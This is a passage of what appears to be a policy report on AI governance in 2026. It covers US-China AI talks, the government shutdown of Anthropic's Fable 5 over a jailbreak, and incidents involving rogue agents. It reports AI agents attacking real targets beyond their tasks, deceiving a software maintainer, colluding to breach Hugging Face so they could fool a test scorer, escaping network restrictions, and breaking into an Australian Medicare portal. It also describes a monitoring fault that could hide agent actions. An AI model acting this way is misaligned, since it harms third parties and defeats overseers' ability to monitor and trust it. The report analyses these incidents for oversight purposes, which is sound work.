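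So the two countries could already check a rule about very large data centres fairly well if they allowed visits, but they couldn't reliably check one about algorithms, small training runs or how people use a model. The worst case for an agreement is a model that becomes dangerous through something they can't reliably check.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI safety when their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent and Vice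 Premier He Lifeng led it.

Negotiating over AI alongside tariffs gives the AI talks powerful sponsors but also makes them vulnerable to other disputes. China suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A dispute over chips could halt the AI talks in the same way.

Later that month, President Xi Jinping visited the White House, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither country promised to limit its AI development. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents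 would count and what each side would tell the other.

Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi used the visit to call for safeguards that would keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports.

China also wants a larger role for the United Nations. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has called for the organisation to be the main channel for governing new technology, according to El Balad's *الصين*. In the same speech, he criticised technological barriers and overly broad ideas of national security, which are Beijing's usual complaints about American chip controls. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, rejects that role for the UN. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence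 dialogue and incident channel*, quotes him saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China has given up little so far by taking its position, since supporting UN rules is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

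Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. No written statement released after the talks included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

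Trump's own description was even looser. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

The Shenzhen promise would be very hard to check even with definitions. Human involvement covers both a commander who reads the evidence before approving each target and one who presses "yes" 200 times an hour. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise that people would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise is firmer because both governments included it in their written accounts, but nobody inspects compliance with it either.

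Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to rent advanced chips abroad, and China objected. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments still scheduled another AI dialogue for 27 November.

### Cooperation that needs little trust

Some agreements are worth making even if the other side might break them. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents. A country that joined did not have to trust the others with its secrets, and a warning it received might save lives.

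An AI incident channel could work the same way. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped and is attacking hospitals in several countries. A warning from the United States would help China protect its hospitals and make China less likely to mistake the attack for a deliberate American one. The United States would gain from sending the warning even if China never sent one in return.

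The channel could still fail for practical reasons. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements about the AI channel leave out who would staff it and what would follow an alert. The two governments could settle this by naming duty officers, listing examples of incidents and holding regular drills. A government may also hesitate to admit an embarrassing accident, so the rules should state that a warning isn't an admission of blame.

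Exchanging test methods needs little trust either. A Chinese developer that learned how to test whether its model could attack power stations would have its own reasons to run the test, because the model might attack Chinese power stations. The countries would not need to exchange scores, which in the race model could encourage a close rival to hurry. They would have to withhold the few tests that contain dangerous instructions. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposes that the US-China AI talks next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could then enforce those duties at home, without foreign inspectors.

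A short pause requires more trust, but a government can limit the risk by making the pause conditional. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The Soviet Union signed the test-ban treaty less than two months later. Kennedy risked little because American aircraft could detect a Soviet test and he could resume his own. Two AI powers could similarly stop their largest training runs for a month and allow visits to their biggest data centres. If one cheated, the other would lose about a month. A permanent limit would be much riskier, and neither country should be expected to accept one before inspectors can search for undeclared chips.

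## What US security agencies did with frontier AI in 2026

While Washington and Beijing were arranging their talks, the US government was using security powers on its own AI companies. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to decide who could have two frontier models. This is the closest thing yet to a direct test of security-led decisions. No agency took over a lab that year, so nobody tested a Manhattan Project for AI.

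### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which made both models, was already in a dispute with the government. It had refused to let the US military use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In March, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) recounts that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media.

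Anthropic's refusal was a safety decision, and the Pentagon punished the company for it. Officials can argue that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the military uses AI, but the Pentagon could have bought its AI from another company. It also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies, which gave every AI developer a reason not to set similar limits. A security agency may want few limits on how its own staff use AI, even if it wants strict safeguards against foreign spies.

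### Secret tests and a voluntary preview

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order about AI systems that are good at hacking. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order gave a group of agencies led by the NSA 60 days to design classified tests of a model's hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision on whether each model counts, after consulting three other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

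The developer of a covered model can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a licensing system.

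The clearinghouse partly addresses the worry that an intelligence agency would keep software flaws secret to use in its own spying, though the NSA will still be tempted to do so.

Secrecy has a practical purpose, because published tests could help attackers and would let developers train a model to do well on them. But developers may not know in advance whether their model qualifies, and the public can't comment on the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch errors in the benchmarks. It also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It suggests letting federally funded research centres check the tests and having the government's standards institute publish selection criteria.

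Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because they would be handing an unreleased model to an American spy agency. Ropes & Gray thinks this could separate the American and foreign AI industries.

Supporters of free markets objected for the opposite reason. In May, when the plan was known only from a newspaper report, the James Madison Institute called it arguably more intrusive than President Biden's rule that companies share test results with the government, a rule Trump had condemned as radical.

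### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to defend computer networks.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Dawn reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

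Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it, and the government acted within about a day. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign citizen anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

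Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "trusted partners" chosen by the government to resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* that these partners included major American companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public could use it again the next day.

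By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both extremely strong.

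Even a 1 per cent failure rate would give an attacker who made 100 independent attempts a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate such attacks. It says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help the attacker.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own engineers on hand to help test them.
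- It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In the letter, Lutnick said that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries might obtain or use the models. Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers' technique had revealed only minor software flaws. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight of the other models Anthropic lists could do the same. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so Chinese spies wouldn't have needed an American model to write that code.

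Anthropic also argues that a user can get past a classifier without getting dangerous help, because it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the jailbreaks reported so far have only got answers to requests within that margin.

The officials still had some reason to worry. Fable 5 had Mythos-level hacking ability behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. One successful technique might also lead to a more dangerous one. But the evidence Anthropic describes shows a weakness at the edge of the safeguards rather than a general failure.

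Anthropic's account needs checking too, because the company was preparing to go public and had a lot to lose. Its first statement mentioned minor flaws but left out the code showing how to exploit one, which it disclosed only later. That code may have been as harmless as Anthropic says, but outsiders couldn't judge this from the first statement.

The government never gave the public its side in any detail, so almost everything the public knows about the technical dispute comes from Anthropic, the company the order harmed. The public learned of the letter only because journalists obtained it. By 23 July, when Rasser's article appeared, it was still unclear exactly what Amazon had reported, whether anyone independent had checked it, and whether Anthropic had had a fair chance to respond. Anthropic said it had at first received only verbal evidence.

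### Whether the shutdown made anyone safer

Without the order, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. Anthropic regularly updates its safeguards, so it would probably have dealt with the technique eventually. But it considered the problem minor, and might not have been willing to fix it if that meant blocking more requests from honest programmers. The government's pressure probably led Anthropic to introduce the new classifier sooner and make it stricter.

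Several organisations share the credit. Amazon's researchers found the weakness, the Commerce Department forced a response, Anthropic built the new classifier and CAISI tested it. Within hours, the order changed who could use the models, and the classifier followed within 18 days. The four commitments could have an effect for longer because they cover future models, although Anthropic had already been working with government testers for almost two years.

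It is doubtful that the shutdown reduced harm. If rival models gave the same help, attackers lost little when Fable 5 was turned off. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from people defending networks. Rasser notes that Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, told a court that losing access was threatening its survival.

Suppose the shutdown cost $1 billion and a major attack using Fable 5 would have cost $100 billion. The shutdown would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point. On the first evening, an official who knew nothing about rival models might reasonably have thought it would. But comparing Fable 5 with them should have taken days at most, and the public shutdown lasted 18.

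The order also covered only one company, although a rule about a dangerous ability should apply to every model that has it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, even though Anthropic says that model could find the same flaws. OpenAI was also under pressure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had complained that government reviews of one of its models were unsustainable.

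The Pentagon dispute makes the choice of target look worse. Rasser says an outside observer could reasonably suspect personal hostility, though his argument doesn't depend on that suspicion. Amazon's motives are also unclear, because it competes with Anthropic in AI but is one of its largest investors.

Nobody has settled whether the order was legal. Export law covers sending technology abroad or giving it to a foreigner in the United States. When someone in Paris types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on its server and only an answer crosses the border. The Harvard Law Review asks whether the company has exported anything. One export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Legion sued on 23 June, arguing that Congress had never clearly given the department such authority. The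 government lifted the controls a week later.

The case supports one argument for security-led development, that a government can act within hours and a company will obey. It doesn't support the claim that officials with secret information will make better decisions. The government reportedly approved Fable 5, banned it days later and then allowed it again, and the public can't tell which of those decisions rested on good evidence.

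### What foreign testers and staff lost

The order cut off access to the models for some of the people who were making them safer. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access even if they lived in the United States and had worked on the models. They regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks but still couldn't use Fable 5. As written, the licence rule also applied to staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

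British testers lost access when outside testing would have been most useful, under an order that treated a close ally's testers the same as Russian spies. If the safeguards had a serious weakness, Anthropic needed experienced people to look for similar ones. A British team could also have given a second opinion on whether the Amazon report justified a ban.

The partial return on 26 June again favoured Americans. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access to Mythos 5 for foreign organisations in Project Glasswing. These partners had already had the model, so withholding it protected no American secret. Leaving them until last also made Europe less safe, because an attacker can look for flaws in a European hospital's software from anywhere. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June order and the ban as part of a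 quiet shift in which security officials, rather than ordinary politics, decide who may use these systems.

An allied government that helped pay for an American model could also lose access to it suddenly and without explanation, unless it had its own copy or a vote on such decisions.

### A review agency with deadlines

Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. He proposes that Congress make CAISI an independent agency with legal power to review frontier models. Each review would take 30 days before the model's release, and outside experts would check the results. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to test the claim before ordering temporary measures. It would have to publish written findings within 30 days, and courts could overturn its decisions.

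The remedy would depend on what the reviewers found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Fix it and monitor the model |
| Moderate help with misuse | Limit who can use the model and keep more detailed records |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Restrict access temporarily and require a fix |
| An acute threat to national security | Issue an emergency order and hold a classified review |

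By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 belonged in the first row, so it would have stayed online while the company fixed it. If the government had evidence that the model belonged in the last row, it would have had to show that evidence to the reviewers. Either way, the emergency review would have ended on 15 June. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed their deadline.

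The review before release might have made less difference than the emergency procedure. Government testers had already examined Fable 5, and the Amazon researchers still found something new within days. Thousands of users will try things that a few reviewers didn't.

Critics of pre-release reviews fear that the reviews would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Lawfare published this warning about licensing after Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, suggested treating AI models like new drugs. The same article accepts that some government review will probably be necessary. Rasser replies that companies already spend weeks testing models before release, so most of the review could happen at the same time. Companies can also plan for a 30-day delay, but not for a sudden worldwide shutdown. His reply is weaker for urgent security improvements, which might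 have to wait for a review of the model that contains them.

A second objection is that AI companies or politicians would control the agency. Many safety researchers already consider CAISI too political, because the commerce secretary can replace its leaders. Rasser would give the leaders fixed terms, limit when they can take industry jobs, and have Congress fund the agency rather than AI companies. He adds that the June process was hardly independent, since it began with one chief executive's message to a cabinet secretary.

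The agency would also need far more people. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received some $30 million since 2024, while a proper budget might be $84 million to $100 million a year. Even then, 72 hours is very short. Rasser says the agency would only have to test one claim, using what it learned from its earlier review of the model. That would work for a narrow jailbreak but might not work for an unfamiliar danger, such as a model that hides its abilities during tests.

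Rasser's proposal involves international participation mainly through mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's security tests. A German company could use a model that had passed an American review without waiting for a German one. Rasser would start with the ten governments in an existing network of AI testing bodies and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. These governments would later agree on common tests, and perhaps eventually on export controls.

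He admits that allies are already trying to depend less on the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) says a grand US-European agreement on AI looks unfeasible for now and recommends smaller steps, such as regular talks. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* is more hopeful, noting that both sides want to test advanced AI and have promised to work towards mutual recognition in cybersecurity.

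Mutual recognition would save time, but allies that simply accepted the American result would add no independent check. To provide one, they would need to see the evidence behind an approval and keep the right to repeat a test.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, after a summer of AI hacking incidents, the government returned to voluntary promises. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord calling for internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves. Amazon, whose report had led to the June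 shutdown, did not sign.

On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced deadlines under the accord. CNA reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and aim to have independent board committees meet to review their compliance. The controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened that summer.

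These promises could lead to useful safety decisions, but the auditors will probably be in a weak position. Each company will choose and pay its own auditors, which is the conflict of interest that Nguyen wants to remove. The auditors may also start work a month before the standards exist. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault can tell the company's board, but the accord gives the government no power to stop a release. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

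### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the government's AI policy as chair of the new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the consumer-protection and competition agency, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Bessent would also belong to it, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

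The Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the days from its first formal meeting on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of AI models. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

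In September, Clayton rejected a pause in AI development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". He compares his task to the government's in the early days of aviation, when it promoted both flying and safety.

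That comparison is less reassuring than he intends. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as make it safe. In 1996, Congress removed the duty to promote air travel after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people and critics said the two goals conflicted. Clayton's Force has both goals, and its chair has already said how much he fears falling behind.

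Its most practical work is on reporting accidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had been practising on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

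The Force responded by demanding that companies disclose such incidents immediately. It then asked Michael to design a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. On 16 October, the NSA, CISA and the government's standards institute published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents. Clayton has said the Force is considering making reports compulsory, according to MeriTalk (2026).

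The visa case is weak evidence that the Force improved safety, because Anthropic had reported it before the Force demanded anything. But months passed between the first application and the disclosure, which shows why a reporting deadline could help. A deadline would work only if companies also had to monitor their models closely, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

Michael is an awkward choice to receive the reports. Anthropic would have to admit its worst mistakes to a man who had publicly called its chief executive a liar and whose department had blacklisted the company. The June shutdown also gave companies reason to fear that even a minor report could get a product pulled from the market. Airlines share more of their pilots' mistakes because pilots can report them to NASA, which doesn't run an airline and can't punish them. An AI reporting system would probably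 collect more information if a similar neutral body received the reports and passed urgent ones to the security agencies.

In early December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement on recent advances in code-breaking, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. The government and several large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to stronger encryption. The White House added that discoveries by AI companies did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. From this warning, unlike the Fable 5 order, the public learned roughly what the danger was and what to do about it.

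The Force is also supposed to reach out to the public, but Trump's announcement gives the groups it names no vote, no access to test results and no right to a reply. The Force could still publish draft recommendations before the February deadline and ask these groups to respond, but the announcement doesn't require it to.

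## What outside evaluators and foreign governments changed

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards but had no say when Washington shut the model down. Most outside evaluators can likewise find a fault, but someone else decides whether to fix it, delay a release or abandon a system. Fixing a fault may take engineers a few days, while abandoning a system could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, so evaluators who regularly persuade companies to fix faults might never persuade one to abandon a system.

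### What the institutes and panels can do

AISI, part of the British government, probably sees more of the leading American models than any other foreign body. Companies let it test some of them before release. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI can also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, to find out what the model can do without them. But no British law entitles AISI to see a model, and AISI can't stop a release.

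AISI also belongs to an international network of government institutes that was founded in 2024. The network has no power over developers, but its members compare testing methods and run joint tests. Some of these tests used languages such as Korean and Swahili, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

The international panels have less direct access to the models. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI review research and explain it to governments, but neither can demand unpublished test results. The UN panel's reports aren't meant to prescribe policies, and the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The panels could influence safety decisions by shaping a law or common standard, but a particular fix or delay would be hard to trace to them.

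### An accident during a British test

In July 2026, AISI set AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and let the agents use the internet so they could download tools. AISI counted 19 actions, across ten runs, that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive its maintainer.

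Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models stayed within the exercise in all 44 of their runs. These aren't reliable failure rates, because the runs affected each other. One agent left instructions online that later agents found and used.

The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour.

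AISI accepts some of the blame. Mistakes in the instructions made some agents believe they had to break the exercise's limits to finish it, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI hadn't specifically told them not to deceive people. OpenAI notes that the instructions did name the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't.

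These attacks would not have happened without AISI's test, so an evaluator can create the kind of danger it is looking for. The clearest change afterwards was to AISI's own work. Its staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and it is adding live monitoring, as well as checks that agents can solve each task as intended. It is also searching past tests for similar behaviour and plans to have METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, review the incident.

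AISI doesn't report that either company changed or delayed a model because of the incident. Both companies learned something about how their models behave with the filters off, and AISI published its mistakes so other evaluators can avoid them. That should make future tests safer, but it isn't evidence that a foreign institute can alter what a company releases.

### GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next major findings concerned OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported them on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for on targets outside its task, all of them simulated this time. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

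OpenAI may have had these results before the release, and may have used them to improve its safeguards. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, says the company strengthened its protections considerably because Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety policy. That explanation doesn't credit AISI, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

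OpenAI did revise its description of the risks six days later. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove the model is reliable in other situations. The revision made the description more honest but didn't change the model.

AISI's influence could be greater than it appears, because the public may never hear about a fault that a tester reports privately and the developer fixes before release. But because AISI's results were published late, a foreign hospital or ministry deciding whether to use Astra in its first three weeks couldn't take them into account.

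### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI and two research groups published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

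The outside investigators were two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read some of the more than 1,000 uncensored transcripts the company gave them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

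The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had accidentally received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most of those that encountered it joined in. This is more worrying than a single faulty agent, because a monitoring system that checks each agent separately could miss what a group is doing.

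The investigators also found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. An outsider who relies on a company's records may therefore be misled even if the company is honest.

Without this investigation, the public would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its own accident. But the investigation covered only seven questions. It left out earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack, so the investigators couldn't say whether those plans were good enough. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would require rerunning the models, interviewing staff and searching the training data for the causes of the behaviour.

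A second review by METR and Redwood led more directly to a fix. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found a fault that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every fault that affected the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified this when they published a summary in October.

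OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system, so its own engineers might have found the faults later. But finding them sooner probably reduced the risk, because a company can't stop an agent's harmful actions if it doesn't detect them. Of the outside reviews described here, this one is the most likely to have changed a developer's safeguards.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI searched for similar incidents and found one in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), one of the company's agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The agent read some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

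Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told no one in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address the public uses to report security problems. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

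OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it, so the inquiry can't be credited with finding it.

It may deserve some credit for faster warnings, which can let a government fix a vulnerability before a criminal finds it. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify organisations before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had also begun monitoring models live during training, which let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had taken at least 29 days to give warning after it recorded the breach.

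But OpenAI made these changes before the hearing, after weeks of bad publicity about Hugging Face as well as Medicare. It might have made them without any pressure from Australia. The inquiry mainly got an executive to commit to them in public, so politicians can hold the company to them.

The Australian government went further in November, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, though it didn't publish the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for significant penalties and a dedicated regulator that would test models independently. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Under the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), however, the government need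 only "consider" making incident reports compulsory. The laws aren't due until 2027.

Australia also joined more than 20 countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Signing the call does not give any of these countries the power to inspect a model.

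### Decisions that began inside the companies

Developers imposed the biggest delays of 2026 themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The wider September pause followed another failure, in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

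OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. This is a clear example of a company giving up a product for safety reasons, and the reports attribute the decision to OpenAI's internal tests.

| Case | Who found the problem | What changed | Was anything delayed? |
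|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July exercise | AISI | AISI's own testing rules | No known delay |
| AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | AISI | No known change to the model | No, OpenAI released it |
| The Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring and training | Yes, some training |
| The review of OpenAI's monitoring | METR and Redwood | OpenAI says it fixed the faults | No known delay |
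| The Medicare portal | OpenAI | Faster warnings to victims | No known delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the model | Yes, the October release |

Nobody in these cases decided not to build a system. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model, and could still use it privately or release a later version.

The table also makes the companies look more independent than they were. Hugging Face's disclosure exposed the July attack, and OpenAI might have reacted less strongly if nobody outside had known about it. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, politicians in several countries were asking about its agents. A company that expects outsiders to learn about its next accident has a stronger reason to prevent one, even if nobody orders it to.

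Companies know about problems long before outsiders do, and they can stop a training run within minutes. To match this, an outside body would need people inside the company and the authority to act on what they saw.

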